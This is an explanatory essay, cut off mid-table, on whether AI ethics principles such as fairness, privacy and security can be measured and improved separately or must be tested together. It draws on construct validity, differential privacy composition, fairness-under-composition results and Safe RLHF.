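# Whether AI ethics principles can be tested one at a time or must be tested together

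## How ethics principles become measurable properties

An AI ethics principle is a broad value that people want an AI system to respect, such as fairness, privacy or transparency. Since about 2016, companies, governments and professional bodies have adopted dozens of lists of such principles. Nobody can observe fairness directly, so anyone who wants to check a system for it must first operationalise it, which means turning it into properties that an observer can record. They must then pick a metric, a rule that assigns the system a number for one of those properties. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans may end up with one number for fairness, another for privacy and a third for security.

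People disagree about whether to test principles separately or jointly. In separate testing, a team measures, improves or judges the model on one principle without regard to the others. In joint testing, the team measures several principles on the same version of the model and judges the results together. Some critics think neither kind of test measures ethics. Much of this disagreement depends on how the words in a policy document were turned into numbers.

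### The lists and their common core

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced more than a third, and no African or South American country produced any on its own.

Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents of the 84 documents into eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six, including dignity and sustainability, each appeared in fewer than half. Security and accountability are missing from the eleven only because Jobin and colleagues put security under non-maleficence and accountability under responsibility, which will matter when counting metrics.

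Later lists overlap heavily with this one. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published seven principles. McCormack and Bendechache (2024) organise *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* around these seven because the other high-level frameworks they found either drew on them or largely repeated them. The seven cover privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability, with security included under "technical robustness and safety". Khan, Badshah and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of AI*, reviewed academic studies instead of official guidelines and found much the same top four: transparency appeared in 17 of 27 studies, privacy in 16, accountability in 15 and fairness in 14, while data security appeared in only four.

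Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives recent working definitions of the five principles. Fairness is the prevention of unjustified discrimination and systematic disadvantage. Privacy covers confidentiality, anonymity, consent and people's control over their personal data. Transparency means disclosing that an AI system is in use, what it is for and roughly how it works, and letting authorised parties inspect how its makers built it. Security is protection against cyber threats and misuse. Accountability is a clear assignment of responsibility for what the system does, so that somebody investigates and fixes failures.

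Almost anyone could agree to these definitions, which is part of the problem. Jobin and colleagues found that some guideline writers used transparency to mean that companies should disclose source code, while others wanted disclosure of the system's limitations or of investments in AI. Few documents defined accountability, and those that assigned it named developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Guideline writers also disagreed over whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

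Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, surveyed 54 AI practitioners and interviewed six. The interviewees complained that there were too many frameworks and that none was clear enough. In the survey, 13% had used ethical design specifications, which describe what an engineer should build, while 28% thought they would find one useful. The sample is small and self-selected, so the percentages are rough, but the complaint is easy to believe because an engineer can't implement "be fair" without a more specific definition.

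### From value to threshold

In *Design for values*, a handbook chapter on building technology around moral values, Van de Poel (2024) describes the values hierarchy, a tool for translating values into design requirements. Values are at the top, norms are in the middle, and design requirements are at the bottom. The norms spell out what respecting each value means in a given setting, and the design requirements are specific enough to build to.

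The standard example of turning a value into a measurable requirement is a hen house. Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of a lecture by Van de Poel, starts with the value of animal welfare. One norm based on that value is that a hen should have enough living space. The resulting requirement is at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area, which an engineer can check with a tape measure. Somebody at the lecture asked whether a person who cared about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all, and Van de Poel granted that his method, which starts from the decision to build one, does not address that question.

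According to the institute's account, the three-level diagram also omits the step of deciding what a value means before deriving a norm from it. Van de Poel calls this step conceptualisation and, in the 2024 chapter, shows how much the design depends on it. If privacy in a health app means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app needs a database of consents and a screen where users can change their minds. If it means that information flows only where people find it appropriate, such as to the doctor but not to the employer, the designers have to work out those norms beforehand and build them in. All three conceptions are respectable, but they lead to different apps, and a test written for one app would make little sense for the others.

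Testing needs two more levels at the bottom of the chain, a metric and a threshold. The threshold is the minimum score a system must reach on the metric, regardless of its other scores. The hen house requirement already includes both, with area in square centimetres as the metric and 450 as the threshold. Here is the whole chain for the bank.

The value is fairness, and the bank has to choose a conception of it. It might hold that each group of customers should get loans at about the same rate, that the model should work equally well for everyone, or that a person who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Suppose the bank chooses the last of these. The norm is then something like "do not refuse creditworthy applicants from one group more often than from another". The design requirement could be that, on a test set of past applications, the model's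 mistakes fall about equally on the groups. For the metric, a busy team might choose the simplest option, the gap in accuracy between groups. The figures below are invented but plausible.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Model approves | 800 | 540 |
| Would repay, model refuses | 60 | 90 |
| Would default, model approves | 60 | 30 |
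| Correct decisions | 880 | 880 |

The model is correct for 88% of the people in each group, so the accuracy gap is zero, and a test report could fairly describe this as a perfect score. Yet the model refuses 60 of the 800 good customers in group A (7.5%) and 90 of the 600 in group B (15%), so a creditworthy person in group B is twice as likely to be refused a loan. The accuracy gap doesn't show this because the model's mistakes in group A are split evenly between wrong refusals and wrong approvals, while in group B three quarters of them are wrong refusals. The bank's norm was about wrong refusals, but the team dropped it in what looked like a technical step, turning the requirement into a metric.

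A fairness test also needs a threshold for how large a gap is too large, and the word "fairness" doesn't supply one. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring What Matters* that practitioners fall back on judgement or on rules of thumb, the best known of which is that the disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. The bank approves 54% of group B and 80% of group A, a ratio of 67.5%, so it fails. But that rule tests for equal lending rates, a conception of fairness the bank did not choose. If the bank had chosen it, the wrongful refusals would have been irrelevant. Whether any lender could satisfy all of these metrics at once is a separate question, which other theorems address.

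The hierarchy leaves out several decisions, such as which groups the bank should compare and whether a customer who repays three months late counts as having repaid. The bank also never finds out whether the people the model refused would have repaid. Someone has to estimate this, so the second row of the table is partly an assumption.

Van de Poel points out that one can also work up the hierarchy, starting from a requirement and asking what purpose it serves. The exercise is quick and useful. Asking why a small accuracy gap is desirable, for example, would have revealed the bank's mistake in an afternoon.

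### Whether a metric captures its principle

Social scientists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a metric captures the concept it is named after. The concept is the "construct", which can't be observed directly, like intelligence or social class, and the metric is one way of operationalising it.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this idea to fairness in AI, arguing that many of the harms people attribute to algorithms come from an unexamined mismatch between construct and metric. They observe that even measuring height requires some assumptions (shoes on or off, standing or sitting in a wheelchair). Measuring socioeconomic status depends far more on assumptions. Income is a common proxy, but it must also be measured. The British benefits system Universal Credit measured it over rolling one-month periods. A worker with a monthly salary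 of £1,000, paid on 30 March and again on 29 April, could be treated as earning £2,000 a month and lose support as a result. The payments were real, but officials misinterpreted their total as the worker's usual monthly income.

Their other example, which is closer to the bank's case, is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants on their risk of reoffending. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but arrests depend partly on what police do. Where police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, the same conduct leads to more arrests, so a model can predict arrests very accurately and still be wrong about the conduct. A test of that model's accuracy gap would have the same problem, because it would check predictions against the same arrests.

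Jacobs and Wallach also distinguish disagreements about how to measure fairness from disagreements about what fairness means. For example, two engineers might disagree over whether to use the approval ratio or the rate of wrongful refusals. If they share a conception of fairness, their disagreement is about measurement, and evidence might settle it. Otherwise it is about values, and Jacobs and Wallach think they should debate those values openly, because arguing in mathematical terms excludes the applicants affected.

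*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models to grade other models, lists several of the checks that Jacobs and Wallach proposed for construct validity. A metric has content validity if it covers all the relevant aspects of the concept. The accuracy gap fails this check because it ignores the kind of mistake. A metric has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same concept. Predictive validity concerns whether the metric is related to observable facts outside the test. For example, a bank might check whether its fairness score is related to the complaints that an ombudsman later upholds. Hypothesis validity concerns whether the measurements support what people already have reason to believe about the concept.

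Testing principles separately assumes that their metrics measure different things. This assumption should be checked, and the most relevant check is discriminant validity, which requires a metric to correlate less strongly with measures of other concepts than with other measures of its own concept. If a "fairness" score and a "safety" score rise and fall together across every model tested, the two tests may be measuring the same thing, and a team that reports them as independent findings would be counting the same evidence twice.

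*Measuring what Matters* (2025) (a different work from that of Rismani and colleagues, despite the title) reviews 445 language model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the review found that more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or no definition, and slightly under half gave no argument or evidence for their validity. The review drew on leading academic conferences, so it did not cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and there is no obvious reason to expect those to be better.

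*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 benchmarks by comparing how each one ranks the same models. Safety benchmarks named for the same concept often agreed only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a scoring format or type of task agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a concept. A buyer who reads "safe" on a specification sheet therefore can't assume that another test of the same name would have produced the same ranking. But the disagreement is weaker evidence against any particular benchmark than it may seem, because one of two conflicting tests may still be right.

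### Common measures for the five principles

The measures that follow are standard ones. Each captures a part of its principle, and it helps to notice which part.

For fairness, the accuracy gap is

gap = | Pr(model correct, given group A) − Pr(model correct, given group B) |

and the team estimates both probabilities by counting on a test set. The same template gives the gap in wrongful refusals: count only the applicants who would repay, and compare how often the model refuses them in each group.

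Privacy has the most mathematical of the measures. Differential privacy is a limit on how much one person's data can change what a model or a query reveals. Let M be the training procedure, which includes some deliberate randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ only in one person's record. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

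Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Under this guarantee, any result of training would be almost as likely if you had never been a customer of the bank. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the two probabilities can differ. The limit is a factor of about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. The number δ (delta) allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails, and engineers usually set it far below one divided by the number of people in the data. Smaller values of either number mean more privacy and, usually, more noise in training.

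Another approach is to attack the model. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. The tester runs the attack on records that were in the training data and records that were not, then reports how often it is right. If the two groups are the same size, random guessing is right 50% of the time. A more informative measure is the share of training records the attack identifies when the tester allows only a few false alarms, because an attacker who can identify even a few people with confidence does them real harm.

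The two measures are connected. Let S be all the results that would lead the attacker to say "this person was in the data". Then, by the inequality, the rate of correct identifications is at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, plus δ. If the attacker accepts false alarms 1% of the time and we ignore δ, the attack can identify at most 1.1% of members with ε = 0.1, which makes it nearly useless, and at most 2.7% with ε = 1. With ε = 8 the inequality rules out practically nothing, so a bank could truthfully advertise "differential privacy" at that setting while promising little protection. Epsilon comes from a proof about the training procedure and holds against every attacker, whereas a failed attack is evidence only about that attack, and a better one may later succeed. Both measures belong to privacy as secrecy on Van de Poel's list of conceptions. Neither measures consent, so a bank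 could score perfectly on both with data that its customers never agreed to share.

Security testers often measure accuracy on altered inputs. Fix the alterations that an adversary could plausibly make, say a loan applicant who can shift declared monthly spending by up to 5% or move a debt from one account to another. The metric is

robust accuracy = share of test cases for which the model stays correct under every permitted alteration

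Nobody can try every alteration on a large model, so the tester runs an attack that searches for a damaging one. The reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, because a better search can only lower it. A model might be 88% accurate on unaltered applications and 61% on altered ones, and the second number depends heavily on the choice of 5%. Robust accuracy also covers only a small part of security as the *AI Index* defines it. Stanford HAI gives the example of a school that keeps its tutoring system on secured servers and trains its staff, and robust accuracy measures neither precaution.

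Transparency covers two different activities, and the first is explaining individual decisions. Explanation fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. If the bank explains its refusals with a short rule about income and existing debts, a tester can run both the rule and the model on the same 1,000 applications. If they agree on 930, the fidelity is 93%. If the explanation is instead a list of the factors that mattered most, the tester can mask those factors and see how far the model's performance drops. If the bank tells people it refused them because of their credit history, but the model does just as well with credit history hidden, the explanation was wrong. High fidelity doesn't guarantee that customers understand an explanation, so researchers also ask people whether they followed it.

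The other activity measures what a company publishes, using a checklist. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. It has 100 indicators: 34 on the resources that went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use and effects. A company scores on an indicator by disclosing enough about it. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and both xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

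The three averages come from somewhat different measurements, so they only partly reflect a rise and fall in openness. Some companies did stop disclosing what they had disclosed the year before. But in 2024 Wan's team began asking companies to submit reports, which revealed information that had not been public. In 2025 they rewrote the indicators and scored several companies for the first time.

The checklist's indicators include the company's policy on deleting data (a matter of privacy), its measures against theft of the model (security) and its protection of whistleblowers (accountability). A company earns each point by telling the public about its policy, however good or bad the policy is, so the checklist still measures transparency. But it would be hard to complete the checklist without also dealing with those three other principles.

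Accountability is the least numerical of the five. A tester can check whether certain documents and roles exist. Stanford HAI's example is a platform that names an accountable owner for its recommendation system, defines in advance what level of harm is unacceptable, records who may approve a release, and keeps procedures for investigating incidents, notifying users and compensating them. The bank can confirm that it has each of these, including a named owner, but no one has a good metric for whether that person could stop a release that the sales department wanted. McCormack and Bendechache looked for scoring criteria under all seven European principles and found well-developed ones for fairness but little more than starting points for the other six.

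### What researchers have published

In October 2025, Rismani and colleagues published the fullest count of such measures. They searched the computing literature for measures of the eleven principles listed by Jobin and colleagues, screened 1,618 papers, and extracted 791 measures from the 257 they kept. They then recorded which part of a system each measure applies to: the input data, the model, the output, the interaction between output and user, or the whole system.

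| Principle | Measures | Share of all | Where most of them look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% | model or output (87.5%) |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% | model or output (67.7%) |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% | input data (63.4%) |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% | user interaction (96.4%) |
| The other seven together | 79 | about 10% | user interaction (62.0%) |

Nearly half of the measures are for fairness. The seven principles in the bottom row include non-maleficence, under which Jobin placed security, and responsibility, under which Jobin placed accountability. By this count, two of the five principles that organisations most often adopt have hardly any measures. That is probably accurate for accountability but probably not for security, because the review included only papers that propose a measure of adherence to an ethics principle, and researchers who study attacks on image classifiers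 seldom have reason to mention ethics. The collection also stops in August 2023, and Rismani and colleagues concentrated on systems each built for one application, so it leaves out most of the measures since devised for general-purpose language models.

Of all 791 measures, 57.3% examine the model and 42.6% the output (a measure can fall under both). Hardly any examine a whole system, and most of those that do are about energy use or emissions. People deal with whole systems, however. A loan applicant's case may involve a model, a web form, a loan officer who can overrule the model, and an appeals desk. The model can pass its fairness test while the officer overrules it mostly in favour of group A. An audience member at the Delft lecture raised the same problem with the values hierarchy, which breaks a value down into requirements for components, although people can see whether the value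 was achieved only by looking at the whole system. Van de Poel first answered that his way of specifying values would probably still apply to whole systems, but that assessing them might be more difficult. Rismani and colleagues looked for a case in which somebody had traced a measurement on a component through to a harm that users experienced, but found none.

They also found that only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with a stated criterion for interpreting the result, and most of those concerned equality between groups. The rest give a developer a number without indicating what would count as a bad result. Only 23 measures (2.9%) fell under more than one principle, such as fairness and privacy together.

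Advocates of separate testing can cite that last figure as evidence that researchers have managed well with one principle at a time, while advocates of joint testing can cite it as evidence of a gap in the research. The count doesn't show which side is right, because it reflects what researchers found convenient to publish, such as fairness papers for fairness conferences.

### Measuring, improving and judging

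The phrase "tested separately" covers three activities, and a person can quite consistently accept it for one of them and reject it for another.

Measuring principles one at a time means computing the metric for one without needing the metric for another. The bank can do this for nearly all the measures above. It needs the model, some test applications and, for the accuracy gap, a record of who belongs to which group. The exceptions are measures defined in terms of two principles, such as the success of a membership inference attack for each demographic group. Separate measurements can also end up applying to different models. If the bank's fairness team measures the accuracy gap in March, and the privacy team retrains the model in May with added noise to lower ε, both teams can report correct results, but the accuracy gap was measured on a model that no longer decides on loans.

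Whether principles can be improved one at a time is a question of cause and effect. An intervention is a change somebody makes to a system to improve one property, and it may also change others. Definitions alone can't show whether it does. A doctor can measure blood pressure and kidney function with separate instruments, but a pill for blood pressure may still damage the kidneys. The bank therefore has to retrain the model, measure every property again and compare the results. If the noise added for privacy reduces accuracy more for group B than for group A, the privacy intervention interacts with fairness, and a team that doesn't measure fairness won't find out.

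Whether principles can be judged one at a time depends on what the verdict is for. A regulator who sets a threshold for each principle judges them separately, and may do so knowing that the interventions interfere with one another, leaving the bank to work out how to meet all the thresholds at once. Even if no intervention affected another principle, the bank might still have two models that pass every threshold, one with the smaller accuracy gap and the other with the smaller ε. To choose between them, it would have to weigh fairness against privacy.

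## The case for testing each principle separately

Supporters of separate testing can accept that the bank must eventually weigh fairness against privacy. They think the bank will do this better if someone has first measured each one alone and decided whether it is good enough. McCormack and Bendechache found that most of the papers they reviewed evaluated a single principle, though common practice is one of the weaker arguments for testing separately.

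### Finding the fault and the people to fix it

Suppose the bank gives its model a single "trust score", which falls from 74 to 69 after an update. Nobody can tell from that what to fix. If instead robust accuracy has fallen from 61% to 48% and the other metrics haven't moved, the security team knows the problem is theirs. They can start by looking at which altered applications the model now misclassifies.

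A metric shows where a problem appears but not what caused it. If a privacy team adds noise that makes a model worse for one group, the failure shows up in the fairness test, and the fairness team may spend weeks rebalancing the training data to fix a problem the privacy team caused. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, argues against improving principles in isolation partly for this reason, and recommends that after every change made for one principle, developers measure the effect on all the others, which would have caught this problem when the noise was added. Finding these effects still requires measuring each principle separately, and Cresswell also asks developers to set a clear metric and, where possible, an automated test for each one.

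Separate testing also suits the way expertise is divided. Checking a differential privacy claim means reading a proof about noise, while checking accountability means reading release records and asking who could have stopped a release. Few people are good at both. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is a whole US government publication on one kind of privacy guarantee. The law has similar divisions. McCormack and Bendechache note that European data protection law requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, while the EU's AI Act creates no equivalent post for trustworthy AI as a whole. They also describe work on mortgage lending by Lee and Floridi, who found that no existing fairness metric suited the case and developed their own, where a generalist would probably have used an existing one.

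Expertise is a good reason to have separate testers, but they still have to talk to each other because their work concerns the same customers. The fairness tester has to know who belongs to group A and who to group B, and as Cresswell points out, this information (age, race) is often the kind that most needs privacy protection. Neither specialist can settle alone whether the bank should hold it.

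### Pass marks and repeatable tests

A model could score 95 for fairness, 90 for privacy and 25 for security on a common scale. Its average of 70 would beat a model that scores 68 on everything, but a separate pass mark of 60 for each principle would rule it out. The case for separate pass marks is partly moral, because the people who benefit from a high score on one principle may not be the people harmed by a low score on another. For example, a bank model's high fairness score doesn't help a customer whose records a thief has copied.

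The best reply is that a regulator who sets each pass mark without looking at the others may demand a combination that no useful model can meet, such as a very low ε together with a tiny accuracy gap. The regulator therefore needs evidence about which combinations are achievable, even if it then applies each mark separately.

Narrow tests are also easier to repeat. If the bank runs the same attack on the same 1,000 applications every quarter, a fall in robust accuracy is evidence that the model has become less robust. Broad assessments are harder to keep fixed, as the Transparency Index's rewritten indicators showed. Still, a test that never changes becomes less useful as attackers improve, and McCormack and Bendechache pass on a warning that developers may game a benchmark to get the score they want.

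The repeatability argument for separate testing has a more basic problem. The bank could run five narrow tests on the same version of the model on the same afternoon and read the results together, which is joint testing. Repeatability is a reason to avoid sprawling tests, and people on both sides can accept that.

### Parts that interact weakly

The most general argument comes from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. His 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity* describes "nearly decomposable" systems, in which interactions are strong within each part and weak, but not zero, between parts. Simon's example was a building with good insulation between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. The cubicles in one room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take far longer to even out. You can therefore ignore the other rooms when studying one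 room over an hour or so, but over several days they matter, mostly through each one's average temperature.

If ethics principles were independent, a team could measure and even improve them one at a time. Some of the bank's interventions are independent in this way. Locking the server room doesn't change who gets a loan, and naming an accountable owner doesn't change the privacy parameter ε. But adding noise for privacy, correcting the model for fairness, and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs so that it resists them, all change the learned parameters that determine the model's loan decisions. Work on any of these three can therefore affect the other two.

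Whether Simon's argument applies therefore depends on the intervention. Researchers have found that privacy scores correlate only weakly with other scores across language models. This mildly supports testing principles separately, but comparing different models doesn't show what happens when someone changes a single model.

### When a guarantee survives combination

Studying a system part by part would be much safer if a property proved for one part still held after that part joined a larger system. Computer scientists call this composition, and their best example of it is differential privacy.

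Later processing can't weaken the privacy guarantee, provided it uses no new personal data. Suppose a program turns the result of private training into "approve" or "refuse". The outcome "approve" corresponds to some set S of original results, and the privacy inequality already holds for every S, so it holds for "approve" with the same ε and δ. The bank can also round the results, publish them or pass them to another department. Cresswell describes a developer who does use new data, taking a second set of records to calibrate a model's estimates of its own uncertainty. The guarantee still covers the people in the training data, but not those in the second set.

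Repeated use does weaken the guarantee, but predictably. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the basic theorem and its short proof. Take two procedures, M₁ with ε₁ and M₂ with ε₂, whose random noise is independent, and ignore δ. The chance of getting results y₁ and y₂ together is the product of the separate chances, and changing one person's record can raise each of those by at most its own factor:

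Pr(M₁(D) = y₁) · Pr(M₂(D) = y₂) ≤ e^(ε₁+ε₂) · Pr(M₁(D′) = y₁) · Pr(M₂(D′) = y₂)

The epsilons add up even if the two procedures are not coordinated, which is a strong point in favour of working part by part.

*Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) shows what happens without such a guarantee. An employer asks its health insurer how many employees have filed claims for a certain condition, and the answer is 416. You join the company, the employer asks again the next day, and the answer is 417. Each number is harmless alone, but together they reveal your diagnosis. If the insurer adds random noise and answers 420 and then 415, the employer still has a fair idea of the total but learns very little about you.

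Weaker definitions of privacy can fail badly when two programs use the same data. Steinke and Ullman imagine a program that asks the user to guess a whole dataset of yes-or-no facts, and releases the true data only if the guess is noticeably better than chance. If the facts look like coin flips, almost nobody could make such a guess unaided, so the program passes a test that requires privacy only on average. A second program, which is differentially private, publishes a scrambled copy of the same data in which each entry is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. That copy is a good enough guess to make the first program release the true data, so an attacker who runs both gets the whole dataset.

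Even with differential privacy, somebody has to track the total privacy loss across models. If eight departments of the bank each train a model on the same customers at ε = 1, each can report a reasonable figure, but the total is ε = 8, which is nearly worthless as a guarantee. More refined theorems give smaller totals in exchange for a small δ, but the bank still has to divide a privacy budget among its departments, and Steinke describes the choice of which parts to favour as a value judgement.

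Fairness behaves much worse. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, mostly use a definition that compares individuals: two people's chances of a good outcome may differ by no more than their qualifications for it do. Take their example of two people with qualifications of 0.5 and 0.01, and suppose they are applying for a loan. The permitted gap is 0.49, and a bank that approves them with chances of 0.5 and 0.01 just complies. Now let both apply to a second bank with the same policy. What each applicant cares about is getting at least one loan:

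stronger applicant: 1 − (1 − 0.5)² = 0.75

weaker applicant: 1 − (1 − 0.01)² ≈ 0.02

The gap is now 0.73, although both banks are fair. In general, a second identical bank multiplies the gap by 2 minus the sum of the two chances, here 1.49, so the gap grows whenever the chances add up to less than one. With five banks it is 0.92. The gap eventually shrinks, because anyone who applies to enough banks gets a loan, but here it takes 71 banks to bring it back under 0.49. However, Dwork and Ilvento also prove that adding another fair bank to a fair set keeps the whole set fair if everyone has at least an even chance of a loan from the existing set and at least an even chance at the new bank.

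You might feel that the second bank hasn't wronged the weaker applicant, whose chance has nearly doubled. Their advertising example is harder to dismiss. An employer and a seller of household goods compete for one advertising slot, and each chooses fairly whom to bid for. The seller wants to reach new parents and outbids the employer for them, so a new parent doesn't see the job advertisement, but an equally qualified person without children does.

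To gauge the size of the problem, Dwork and Ilvento simulated 100 students who could each be invited to either a seminar or a free pizza lunch at the same hour, but not both. They tried five rules for students whom both organisers wanted. When a rule always favoured one event, that event's invitations stayed fair. In every other case, between 14% and 42% of pairs of students had chances of an invitation that differed more than their qualifications allowed. One repair is to pick an event at random for each student and run only that event's fair procedure. This shrinks every gap in proportion, but in the simulation it also cut the benefit from the invitations by about half, or about 40% after some adjustment.

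Later researchers have found the same difficulty in larger systems. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (2019) shows that a recommender system built from fair parts isn't guaranteed to be fair. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan studied decisions made in stages, such as when a company hires a team and later promotes its best performer.

These results count against testing each component separately, which is different from testing each principle separately. An auditor who cared only about fairness could find the wider gap by following applicants across both banks, without asking about ε. But the results do weaken the argument about finding faults. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of single components can't safely be used to judge a system fair or unfair, because a part that looks unfair alone may be correcting for another part.

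### Rating helpfulness and harmlessness apart

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that shows how a model can be measured on each principle separately and still be improved on them together. The experiment builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

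A rater asked which of two answers is "better" has to weigh several qualities at once. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is a refusal that mentions the legal risks, and the other is complete and well organised. To pick an overall winner, the rater must first decide how much weight to give helpfulness against harm, and different raters will decide differently.

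Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers mark each answer as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then rank each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when asked which answer was better overall. If raters would agree half the time by chance, the separate questions produced agreement 17 to 19 points above chance, compared with 12 for the overall question. In spot checks, the researchers also approved at least 90% of the separate ratings but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. Asking narrower questions brought a useful gain, though the raters still disagreed about a third of the time, and the evidence comes from a single labelling project.

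For training, the researchers recombined the two ratings by having the model maximise predicted helpfulness while keeping predicted harm under a limit. A multiplier set how heavily harm counted, rising when the model exceeded the limit and falling when it was under. They compared this with adding the two scores at a fixed weight, trying seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their test questions fell from 53% to 2.5%. Greater helpfulness could not make up for exceeding the limit, but because the limit applied to average harm, very safe answers could make up for a dangerous one.

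Later work has mostly supported the design. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), also from Peking University, again found that models trained on separate ratings did significantly better than models trained on a single preference. That result is about the finished models, so it doesn't show whether agreement among raters would rise again. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) also keeps the two kinds of rating separate and optimises for both together. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out, however, that the 2023 method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will stay within the limit.

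Diagnosis, expertise and repeatability are all reasons to measure each principle separately, and the customer whose records were stolen is a reason to give each its own pass mark. But none of these justifies retraining the model for privacy without checking what happens to group B. Only a weak interaction between the two principles could justify that, and the bank won't know that the interaction is weak until it has measured both.

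## The case for testing the principles together

Cresswell would advise the bank not to assume that the interactions are weak. The argument covers five aspects of trustworthy AI: fairness, privacy, explainability, robustness, and uncertainty quantification. Robustness here mostly means staying correct on deliberately altered inputs. Uncertainty quantification means having a model indicate how uncertain its predictions are, for example by giving several possible answers when uncertainty is high.

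Cresswell considers one standard technique for most of these aspects: differentially private training for privacy, adversarial training for robustness, LIME for explainability, and conformal prediction for uncertainty quantification. LIME fits a simple model around a single decision to estimate which facts about the applicant drove it. Conformal prediction makes the set of possible answers just large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. For fairness, Cresswell considers several ways of narrowing the gaps between groups.

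The five aspects form ten pairs. For each pair, Cresswell asks whether a technique for either aspect has harmed the other, and finds at least one reported harm in every pair. Private training can widen the accuracy gap between groups, and explanations can help an attacker work out who was in the training data. Cresswell reasons that if such harms were rare, a survey limited to one technique per aspect would have found none for at least one pair. So they must be common, and a developer who adds one fix after another should expect later fixes to undo some of the earlier ones.

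### How much the examples prove

One of the twenty directions is empty. Cresswell describes two ways explanations can harm fairness: they can be less faithful to the model for some groups than for others, and they can hide the model's reliance on something like race. But Cresswell doesn't discuss whether correcting a model for fairness makes it harder to explain. The gap is small, and filling nineteen of the twenty directions would still be impressive if blanks were likely.

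Cresswell's examples are probably not representative. Cresswell openly looks only for harm, because someone managing risk needs to know what can go wrong. The techniques are also popular, so researchers have studied many of the pairs repeatedly. Suppose there are 50 independent studies for each of the twenty directions, and nine in ten studies find no harm. The chance that all 50 studies of one direction find no harm is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the chance of finding at least one harmful example in every direction is about 90%. The 50 is a guess, and surely too high for some pairs. Still, a nearly full table is weak evidence that harm is the usual result.

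Some of the table's entries also describe something other than a falling score. For example, an attacker can alter an application so that LIME's explanation changes while the model's decision stays the same. Cresswell counts this as explainability harming robustness, but the model's robust accuracy hasn't changed. The bank just has to protect the explanation as well. Entries that do describe a falling score don't give the size of the change, so an accuracy gap that grows by a tenth of a point is recorded the same way as one that grows by ten points.

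Finding out how common conflicts are requires counting the pairs that work together as well as those that conflict. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) came close to doing this. They took 30 pairs of protections that earlier researchers had not tried together, applied each pair to image classifiers, and checked whether each protection still worked about as well as it did alone. Their results imply that 22 pairs combined without conflict and eight did not, and that adjusting the settings resolved the conflict in one of the eight.

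That is weaker evidence against Cresswell's claim than it looks, because 24 of the 30 pairs involve a watermark or fingerprint, which helps an owner prove that someone has stolen a model or dataset and has little to do with fairness or privacy. Duddu and colleagues also set aside the ten pairs in which both protections act during training. Those ten include every pairing of private training, fairness correction and adversarial training, the three interventions that matter most to the bank.

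In *Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) searched the literature for both helpful and harmful interactions between principles. Their catalogue has ten entries.

| Aspects | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Mixed | Resisting attacks tends to cost accuracy with large training sets, but can add to it with small ones |
| Accuracy and fairness | Harmful | Fairness corrections usually lower overall accuracy and never raise it |
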